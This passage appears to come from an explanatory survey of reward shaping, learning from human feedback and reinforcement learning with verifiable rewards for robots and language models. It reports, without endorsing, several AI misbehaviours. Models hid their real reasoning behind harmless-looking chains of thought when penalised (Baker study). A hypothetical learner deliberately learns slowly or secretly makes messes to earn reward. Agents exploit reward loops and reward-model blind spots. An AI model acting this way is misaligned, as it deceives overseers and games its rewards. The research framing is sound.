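One possible source is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used small vision-language models to train simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a window or a microwave. The tasks themselves gave a reward only while the object was in its goal position.

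The arm first moved around without guidance while the program saved images of the scene. The program then showed the vision-language model pairs of these images with a short description of the goal, and asked which image was closer to the goal. A separate network learned to score images to fit the answers, and its scores became the potential. The program repeated this throughout training, so the potential kept changing, but the guarantee still holds when the potential changes.

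The vision-language models were poor at comparing images. Müller and Kudenko tested them on 10,000 comparisons for each of seven tasks, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%. Always picking the first image would have been 49.5% accurate. In four of the tasks, the model picked the second image at least 80% of the time.

Even so, in all five tasks of the main comparison, agents with these potentials learned faster than agents with only the task's own reward. Müller and Kudenko also tried adding a learned score directly to the reward. This worked about as well as the potentials in two of the tasks, but interfered with learning a good policy in the other three. In the two tasks outside the main comparison, where the vision-language model did no better than chance, the potential still helped slightly. These comparisons used five training runs per method.

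In a further test on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave correct answers at a chosen rate. When every answer was wrong, the potential rewarded the arm for moving away from success. The arm started slowly but still learned the task, and over the whole of training it did better than with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may have made it explore more. Better guidance began to speed up learning at an accuracy of about 60%.

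Wiewiora's result predicts this, since experience can correct a wrong guess. But the arm could sometimes open the door by chance, and a misleading potential would probably do more harm in a task where chance successes are very rare.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee and so can change the best policy. Designers sometimes want that change, as when they add a bonus for smooth movement to rule out jerky ways of reaching the goal.

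### Rewards that language models write

A language model can also write the reward function itself, as a short computer program. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 do this for a set of small grid worlds. In one of them, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

After 3,000 practice games without shaping, the agent succeeded 2.3% of the time. With a reward function from a single request to the language model, it averaged 58.3% across ten runs, but the resulting agents ranged from near-perfect to complete failures. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random starting points. They estimate that the choice of reward function accounted for 96% of the variation in success, though the plausible range runs from 66% to 100%.

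One of the reward functions failed in the same way as the bicycle's. The language model had included a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward. Completing a grid world earns at most 1 point, so fifty steps forward were worth at least as much as success. The agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. Other reward functions failed because they contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers for different actions.

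Wang and colleagues then let the language model revise its reward function up to three times. After a trial run of 500 games, the model received the results, along with a warning if they showed signs of a known type of failure, such as high reward with little success. Success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6%, close to the 100% achieved with a human-designed reward.

Extra practice does not explain the improvement. An unshaped agent that played 4,500 games, the same total as the revised version, still succeeded only 4.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the agent needed help within that many games, though it doesn't show what a hundred times more practice would do.

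The revisions themselves may not have been responsible, because the prompt for the revised version had also listed common mistakes to avoid. When Wang and colleagues put the same list and a full description of the environment into the first request, Haiku's first attempts averaged 79%. First attempts by two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged 91% and 99.5%. Across these three models and two tasks, revision brought no statistically reliable improvement after correcting for the number of comparisons.

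Shaping did not help in every task. In FourRooms, where the agent must find its way through several rooms, it succeeded 27% of the time without shaping and less often with any of the shaped rewards, including the human-designed one. In a harder puzzle with a blocked door, no method succeeded more than 1% of the time.

The warnings could also mislead the language model. Wang and colleagues tried the method on simulated running and hopping tasks that had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the agent moved. High reward with no success set off the warning every time, and the language model responded by removing working parts of the reward function.

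### Rewards for steps of reasoning

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems usually gets a single reward at the end for a correct answer. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of the reasoning, so a solution that went wrong only at the last line can receive a higher reward than one that was wrong throughout.

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the first large training set for such models came from people who judged each step by hand. To save this labour, other researchers have a language model finish a partial solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If it succeeds 30% of the time before a step and 60% after it, the step was probably a good one.

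Human labels can add knowledge that the language model lacks, because a person may recognise a promising step that the model would not know how to continue. The automatic method only measures what the model can already do from that step, so it spreads the information in the final reward over the steps without adding knowledge. On a parity problem, such a model's success rate would stay near 50% until it had almost everything right. The survey reports that automatic labels are often worse than human ones, and that researchers have had better results from combining the two.

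Step scores can also reward the wrong thing if training adds them up. A solution with four steps scored at 0.9 gets 3.6, while a rambling one with ten steps at 0.6 gets 6. This happens for the same reason that the bicycle went in circles: each additional step adds reward whether or not it makes progress. The survey reports that Cheng and colleagues identified summing as a main cause of the problem, and reduced it substantially by using the lowest score from each point onwards instead. In the example, the short solution would then get 0.9 and the rambling one 0.6.

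Potential-based shaping is another remedy. If the score estimates the chance of success, a designer can treat it as a potential and reward only the change at each step. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 70% earns 0.3, while one that only restates earlier work earns nothing. Over a whole solution, these rewards add up to a total fixed by the starting point, provided that the finished solution has a potential of zero, so padding cannot make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

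Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, propose a potential of this kind for the length of an answer. They trained a model to predict, at every token, how much text remains. Its predictions could give a language model feedback on length throughout an answer instead of only at the end, but they leave its use in reinforcement learning to future work.

Most extra rewards for language models are meant to change what the model writes. Developers reward a particular format or style, or penalise long answers. One method gives no reward to answers over a length limit, and tightens the limit as training goes on. A correct solution that needs more room then gets no more reward than a wrong one, so the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for shorter answers.

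Rewards that target the reasoning itself carry a further risk. The survey reports that Baker and colleagues penalised undesirable reasoning in models' chains of thought. Light pressure could improve performance, but under strong pressure the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning that hid what they were doing.

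## Does human feedback add knowledge, or select among what the learner can already do?

A designer who writes a reward function has to decide in advance what to reward. A person can instead watch the agent and respond to what it does, for example by pressing a button for "good" or "bad", or by picking the better of two attempts. From this feedback the agent learns what people want, which it often could not discover alone. It usually learns much less about how to achieve it, because a person can only approve of behaviour that the agent has already produced.

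### Three meanings of "good"

Suppose a trainer presses "good" when a cleaning robot heads for a dirty room. The simplest design treats each press as a reward and trains the robot to collect as many as possible. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, describes how such a learner might pursue reward in ways the trainer did not intend. If the trainer stops giving rewards once the learner has mastered the task, it could earn more by learning slowly. It could secretly make a mess to be rewarded for cleaning it up. If the trainer criticises more than they praise, it could do better by making the trainer want to leave.

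*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) proposed an agent that avoids some of these problems by not planning ahead. It learns to predict how much reward the trainer will give for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Because it ignores later rewards, it has no reason to go round in circles to collect them. In Tetris, the agent cleared more than 50 lines per game on average by its third game, which Knox and Stone say is about ten times faster than the best agents that learned alone. But other Tetris programs have learned to clear many thousands of lines by practising for much longer, so the trainer mainly made learning faster.

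TAMER assumes that an action in a given situation always deserves the same feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The dog actually followed a script. On its first two attempts, it walked straight through the green squares, avoided them by a roundabout route, or took the shortest safe route. On its third attempt, it took the roundabout route for every participant.

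The trainers rated the first step of that third attempt on a scale from −50 to 50. Their average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had taken the shortest one. They rated the same step differently because they were judging whether the dog had improved.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

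*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* and then follows its current policy, and *V*(*s*) is the reward it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 5, so a trainer should praise it. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5, so the trainer should criticize it. The best action's advantage is by then nearly zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without the agent unlearning it.

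COACH changes the policy directly, without first learning to predict the feedback. After feedback *f* on an action, it updates the policy's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α *f* ∇π(*a*|*s*) / π(*a*|*s*),

where ∇π(*a*|*s*) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback changes nothing. The algorithm also has to allow for human reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues applied each piece of feedback to what the agent had been doing 0.2 seconds earlier, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used a delay of just over a second.

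MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours. It also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still when the robot saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave one more reward. This reward was smaller than the earlier ones combined, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still and the robot drove forward.

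This is weak evidence that COACH is better in general, because the only trainer was one of the researchers and the team reported no measured comparison. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on a poor policy even with the kind of feedback it was designed for, which matches the advantage. They proved that a modified version converges with this and two other kinds of feedback.

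Policy Shaping, which Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats feedback as fallible evidence about which action is right. Suppose a trainer's judgements are correct 80% of the time, and an action is initially as likely to be right as wrong. By Bayes' rule, each "good" multiplies the odds that the action is right by four, and each "bad" divides them by four. After three "goods" and one "bad", the odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. The agent can combine this estimate with what it has learned from the task's own rewards. Cederborg points out that a very negative trainer is no problem for such a learner, because it can learn from criticism what to avoid.

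According to *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020), methods of this kind have generally worked better than adding human feedback to the task's reward. But Policy Shaping, like TAMER, assumes that the trainer's standards stay fixed. If a trainer praises the dog's roundabout route as an improvement, the agent will treat the praise as evidence that the route is correct.

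### How people use rewards

In a 2006 study, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people training a simulated robot used rewards both to judge what it had just done and to suggest what it should do next. An ordinary reinforcement learner would credit the second kind of reward to its last action and so strengthen the wrong behaviour.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether human rewards would work on a learner that tries to maximise them. In their first experiment, 39 people taught a "school" of virtual dogs to follow a path into a house and stay out of the garden. Each dog made one move, and the trainer responded on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Over 24 dogs, the trainers judged every possible move.

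Ho and colleagues then added up the rewards for sequences of moves, using the trainers' own judgements of what a dog would like. Of the 39 trainers, 36 had created a loop that a dog could follow forever without entering the house, gaining points overall on each lap. One six-step loop went along the path, into the garden and back to the start, and earned an average of 1.2 points per lap. This is the same problem as with the bicycle that rode in circles. The rewards still made sense as messages, since a step along the path was correct each time the dog took it.

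Trainers reduced their rewards as a dog improved. In another experiment, after a dog had done the task perfectly for seven days of game time, the six-step loop earned an average of 0.19 points, not reliably different from zero. But the trainers still rewarded individual steps along the path, so shorter loops could still earn a positive total.

In a further experiment, 180 people trained dogs that actually learned. Some dogs maximised reward, and others treated feedback as evidence about the right action. In the last few of the ten sessions, both kinds usually stayed on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. The reward maximisers kept collecting rewards on the path, and their trainers did not cut the rewards to stop them.

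The reward maximisers could learn the whole task, since simulated trainers taught it to all of them by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing wrong moves. Human trainers might have discovered this method with more practice, as ten short sessions gave them little time to diagnose the problem. But Ho and colleagues found the same pattern when the learners looked like children, so it does not depend on how people think about dogs. Sarin, Ho and colleagues similarly found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021) that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval.

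### Learning from comparisons

A trainer who only has to say which of two attempts is better does not need to keep to a consistent scale of rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons to train agents in simulated robotics and video games. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The agent practises, and the program saves short clips of what it does.
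2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that the scores predict the person's choices.
4. The agent learns by reinforcement to earn high scores from the reward model.

The reward model treats the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

*e*^(*r*₁) / (*e*^(*r*₁) + *e*^(*r*₂)),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If clip 1 scores two points higher, it is about 88%.

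With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a person taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The person only had to recognise which clip looked more like a backflip, not define one mathematically or be able to do one. The answers contained at most one bit each, the limit Turing pointed out for rewards. All 900 together held at most about as much information as 113 characters of plain text. The robot learned what to aim for from these answers, and it worked out how to move its leg through much more practice in the simulator than anyone watched.

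The robot could not do a backflip at the start, so the person could not select one from its early attempts. In each comparison, the person favoured the attempt that came a little closer, and practice then produced better attempts to compare. This is shaping in Skinner's sense, except that the trainer judges pairs of attempts instead of giving food.

OpenAI researchers soon applied the method to language models. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then trained them with human comparisons of their answers. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model probably did not know more. The training had mostly taught it to use what it knew in the way people wanted, though some of the improvement came from the demonstrations.

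*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) still describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the standard way to fit language models to people's preferences. Some newer methods train the model directly on people's comparisons of outputs, without a separate reward model, and others replace some of the human judgements with a language model's. Where a program can check the answer, developers can instead use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Human comparisons remain most useful for qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as whether an explanation is clear.

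### The selection argument

A reward model is unreliable on text very different from what people compared. Developers therefore usually penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

average *r*(*y*) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y* and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log[π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)] over the answers that the new policy π gives. It is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and positive otherwise.

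A short derivation shows which policy is best. The objective can be written as a single sum over all answers:

−β Σ π(*y*) log( π(*y*) / [π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)] ).

The quantity in square brackets is like a new set of probabilities, except that it may not add up to 1. Let *Z* be its total over all answers, and define π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*, which does add up to 1. The objective then becomes

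β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second term reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*(*y*)/β) and then rescaled.

For example, suppose β is 1 and there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
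|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Answer B becomes more than four times as likely. Answer C has by far the highest reward, but the reference model never gives it, and no reward can raise a probability of zero. By this argument, human feedback can only select among answers the model could already give.

Selection can still have a large effect. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts. If that answer has a reward of 10 and all others have 0, its probability rises about 22,000-fold, to about 2%. (If answer C in the table started at one in a million, it would reach only 1.3%, because answer B also gains.) The chance of getting the excellent answer at least once in 100 attempts rises from 0.01% to nearly 90%, so a user would reasonably conclude that the model had learned something.

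### Limits of the argument

Real language models never give any text a probability of exactly zero, so the formula does not rule out any answer. A proof that the reference model writes once in 10⁴⁵ attempts would become as likely as all other answers combined if its reward were about 104β higher than theirs. That is a very large advantage when β is 1, but Chu set β to 0.004 in his experiments, where an advantage of about 0.41 would be enough.

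Training would still not find the proof, because the model has to write it before anyone can reward it. The formula gives the best policy but not how long training takes to reach it. In practice, the model's coverage limits what training can find. Najar and colleagues similarly point out that a robot that receives only evaluations has to try different actions until it happens to perform the best one.

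A trainer can get round this by prompting the behaviour before rewarding it. In MacGlashan and colleagues' work, the trainer first taught the wheeled robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and finally gave it a large reward that covered the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. The reward only strengthened what the robot had just done, but the robot had done it because the trainer guided it.

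Repeated rounds of training also weaken the argument. If developers use the newly trained model as the next reference, a second round multiplies the probabilities again. The probability of the one-in-a-million answer rises from 2% after one round to 99.8% after two. More importantly, each round produces new attempts to judge, including some that the original model would almost never have made, as happened with the backflip. These new attempts help only if people can tell which ones are improvements, and people could not tell that from the final answers to a parity problem.

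The formula also treats each answer's reward and probability as separate from those of other answers, but neural networks generalise. If people consistently prefer answers that explain technical terms, a reward model may give high scores to such answers on subjects where nobody compared answers. The language model may also start explaining terms in response to prompts that were not in its training. A modest number of judgements can therefore change its behaviour in many situations beyond those people judged.

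Some of those generalisations will be wrong. Chu notes that language models can exploit a reward model's blind spots. If the reward model mistakenly gives a bad answer 10 points, training will make that answer 22,000 times more likely, just as it would a good one.

### Comparisons and corrections in words

A comparison between two attempts gives at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable. If the learner is 90% sure which attempt the person will prefer, the answer provides about 0.47 bits on average. A sentence can contain much more, which is why the theory of learning from language feedback predicts large savings from corrections.

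In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues studied how much people teach with ordinary language. In their game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. The colour of a shape determined whether it gained or lost points, and its form determined how many. There were 36 possible scoring schemes. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and after each round the teacher sent the learner chat messages.

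The learner would need at least six yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding the right scheme, since five can distinguish only 32 schemes. But a teacher could give the whole scheme in one message, such as "pink is good, yellow is bad, squares count most and triangles least". The learner already knew how to steer and collect shapes, so it only needed to be told what was valuable. It could not have learned this from any amount of practice without some information about the points.

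Sumers and colleagues sorted the messages from 104 pairs of people into three kinds. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34%, and statements of what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better", in 6%.

They then built artificial learners to use all three. One program estimated how positive or negative each message was and identified which shapes it referred to. It applied "good job" to all the shapes the learner had just collected, "top left" to the shapes in that corner, and "yellow is bad" to every yellow shape. A more sophisticated version also treated a bare mention like "pink circles" as approval and unmentioned shapes as less valuable.

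With live human teachers, this version averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 44.3% for human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. Sumers and colleagues also gave the program one kind of message at a time and tested it on 100 new arrangements of shapes. It scored 58.2% after learning from descriptions, 50.4% from praise and criticism, and 31.7% from statements of what it should have done. A description of which shapes are valuable helps with every arrangement, whereas being told the best corner in one arrangement helps little with the next.

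Praise and criticism did better than a simple count of bits would suggest, because the learner knew which shapes it had just collected, so "good job" gave it information about several of them at once. The strength of the wording also mattered. Descriptions helped only because Sumers and colleagues had given the learner lists of words for each colour and shape, so that it could interpret "magenta" as pink. Human teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise and criticism as the learner's score improved, which makes sense if the learner first needs to find out what is valuable and later only needs to know whether it has understood.

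## How far can a learner get by practising alone?

A program that practises alone can surpass every human player of a game if each attempt takes little time and computing power and the rewards are informative enough. Language models also improve by practising on problems with checkable answers, but researchers disagree about whether this practice enables them to solve any problems they could not solve before.

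### Go and Minecraft

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself, starting with random moves. At each turn, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search program used this output to look ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so the team trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

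The team also trained a network of the same design on games between strong human players. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did and played better at first, but within 24 hours of training the self-taught network was beating it. The self-taught network learned the ladder, a simple capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

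A network that only imitates people is unlikely to become much better than them, so this comparison doesn't show that human games are useless to a program that also practises. AlphaGo Master learned from human games before it played itself. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days beat Master 89 games to 11. But Master also relied on features that people had designed to describe the board, so the human games may not be why it lost.

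AlphaGo Zero had no teacher, but its designers gave it the exact rules, which let it work out the position after any sequence of moves in its search and the winner of every finished game. Self-play gave it an opponent of its own strength at every stage. A beginner that wins half its games gets one bit of information from each result. If it played only a champion and won one game in a thousand, each result would carry about 0.01 bits on average.

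In Minecraft, the agent has to learn the rules as well. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds there without human data. To reach a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, smelt the ore, and make an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action, and then practises mostly on those predictions.

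The designers helped in two ways. In each game, they gave the agent a point the first time it obtained each of 12 items leading up to and including a diamond. Like the graded series of doors in the keypad example, these rewards split one long search into short ones, and only someone who knew the recipe could have written the list. The designers also made blocks break faster, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a button down for long enough. Other algorithms with the same rewards got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond, so the staged rewards alone were not enough.

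### When every attempt fails

A language model that practises mathematics usually gets no points for the equivalent of an iron pickaxe. In a common RLVR method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model tries each problem several times and training compares the attempts with one another. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, give the formula for the advantage of attempt *i*, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

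*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and is right once, with a reward of 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right attempt then has an advantage of about 2.65, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.38. Training makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

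If a model's success rate on a problem is one in a thousand, a group of eight attempts contains a success about once in 125 visits, and the model learns from the problem only on those visits. At a success rate of one in a million, it learns about once in 125,000 visits.

The update also vanishes when every attempt succeeds. Xu, Bai and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on 12,000 mathematics problems. The share of problems it solved on every attempt rose from near zero to over half within 50 updates, and later settled at about 75%. After 250 updates, the model failed every attempt on only about 5% of the problems.

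The team made the easy problems useful again by joining them in pairs, so that the second problem needed the answer to the first. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, was 23.3% after ordinary training, 30.5% after training on the pairs, and 37.9% after training that moved in stages from single problems to chains of three. The extra help consisted of harder exercises in a useful order and did not show the model how to solve them.

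### Comparing trained models with their base models

A model's accuracy on a single attempt can rise because it has learned something new, or because it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell which had happened by giving models many attempts. If practice extends what a model can solve, the trained model should stay ahead of its base model when both get the same number of attempts, however large.

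The study compared models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. The mathematics tests ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME and olympiad questions. Other tests covered programming and problems that combine text with images. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, with no worked examples.

The trained models did better than the base models when given one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all the benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts.

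Suppose a test has two problems, and practice makes the model much better at one but leaves it unable to solve the other. The curves can then cross.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

With enough attempts, a model may reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where a model can hardly succeed by guessing because its solution has to pass every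 test.

Other checks supported this conclusion. The base model also solved nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. For two of these problems, it gave the trained model's answers about as high a probability per token as the answers it was most likely to write itself. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole curve above the base model's.

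Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't give them new reasoning abilities. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second is based on fairly short training of small and medium-sized models, mostly with a reward only for the final answer, and the researchers left open whether much more training would change the result.

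### Problems gained and problems lost

The conclusion also depends on what counts as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) sets a strict standard: the trained agent must solve some problem that the base agent would not solve in any number of attempts. Taken literally, hardly any training could meet this standard, since a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. Experiments usually stop at a few hundred attempts. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of being solved within 256 attempts (pass@256), so it will usually look unsolvable. If training makes such a problem easy, the model has gained an ability that no user would have found by asking the base model repeatedly.

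An average can hide gains on problems that a model could not solve before. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while a model with seven billion parameters practised mathematics. The model became able to solve some problems early in training that the base model had failed 256 times. But it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved at least once, so the total number of problems it could solve fell.

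Chance may explain some of this movement in both directions. If a model solves a problem on average once in 500 attempts, there is a 60% chance that it fails 256 times in a row. A second set of 256 attempts then has a 40% chance of containing a success, even with no training in between.

Chen and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight. This raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, whereas updates on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop grew with the success rate. They scored a wrong answer −1. Without GRPO's comparison within the group, this score makes failed attempts less likely even when every attempt fails, so practice can still push the model to try something else, though without indicating what to try.

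They attribute the losses to spending most practice on problems that don't need it. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256. More practice on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

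*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that, after training, a model can fail to solve some problems that the base model solved only occasionally. It tested a training method that protects such problems, and most of the method's advantage came from keeping them solvable. The test covered one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes that crossing pass@k curves reflect how training moves probability between problems, and do not show an absolute limit on what the base model can become.

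### Longer practice

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, tested whether much longer training would let a model solve problems that its base model could not. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and on tasks unlike its training problems, but levelled off on other tasks. The survey suggests that RLVR studies often seem to conflict because their base models differ in how well they already suit the task.

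*Scaling Up RL* (2025), another NVIDIA report on prolonged training, shows how much support a long training run can need. The learner was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been taught to write long chains of reasoning through distillation from a stronger model. It practised on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Programs earned partial credit based on the share of tests they passed, and puzzle solutions also earned graded rewards.

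The training took about 16,000 hours of graphics-processor time, split into a series of runs. The team watched the learner's scores and intervened between runs. When the scores fell or stopped rising, it reset the reference model, which the KL penalty keeps the learner close to. When the learner began to repeat itself without stopping, the team added a penalty for unfinished answers. It also added new kinds of problem and changed the number of attempts and the maximum length of an answer.

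Average pass@1 rose from the model's starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Like any gains measured on single attempts, these could come from the model more reliably producing solutions it could already find. Nobody wrote solutions for the model during these runs, but it had learned from another model's solutions beforehand, and people closely managed its practice.

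### Learning from a starting score of zero

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a benchmark called DELTA to test whether practice can teach a model to solve problems it never solves at first. One set of tasks is based on Manufactoria, an old computer game where the player designs a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new programming language for the factories and generated new puzzles, so no model could have seen either during pre-training. The prompt explained the language and included one small factory as an example.

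In the main experiment, the factory had to accept only tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with four billion parameters failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was very probably below one in 4,000. GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress, as the formula predicts.

The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test tapes that its program handled correctly. The model improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, writing almost no fully correct programs. This is probably because a poor program can earn partial credit. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes every test in which it should accept.

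But the partial credit had made full solutions slightly more likely. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete success, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would give about four correct programs to learn from. On the test puzzles, the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving all of them. This is the clearest evidence in the debate that reinforcement learning can produce a skill beyond the base model's practical reach.

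Practising on a sequence of tasks could replace the partial credit, but only if the intermediate tasks were well chosen. The model first practised on simple factories, then on one of two sets of intermediate puzzles that were similarly difficult. Practice at recognising repeated colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the final task, while practice at treating colours as digits and comparing the numbers did not. Choosing the right set required some understanding of what each had in common with the final task.

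In the main experiment, nobody showed the model how to build a factory, apart from the small example in the prompt. But Sun and colleagues supplied the test tapes and the graded reward, and changed the reward at a suitable time. Without such help, the model learned nothing. In a variant, they also told it which tests its program had failed, which brought the sudden improvement sooner but made training less stable. Even with partial credit, the model never wrote a fully correct program for a harder set of Manufactoria puzzles.

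A second DELTA task tested how far a new skill extends. The model practised writing programs that simulate balls bouncing in boxes, with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving box. After training, it wrote correct programs for several new pairs of complications 60% to 70% of the time, up from almost never. It still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

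### Combining known skills

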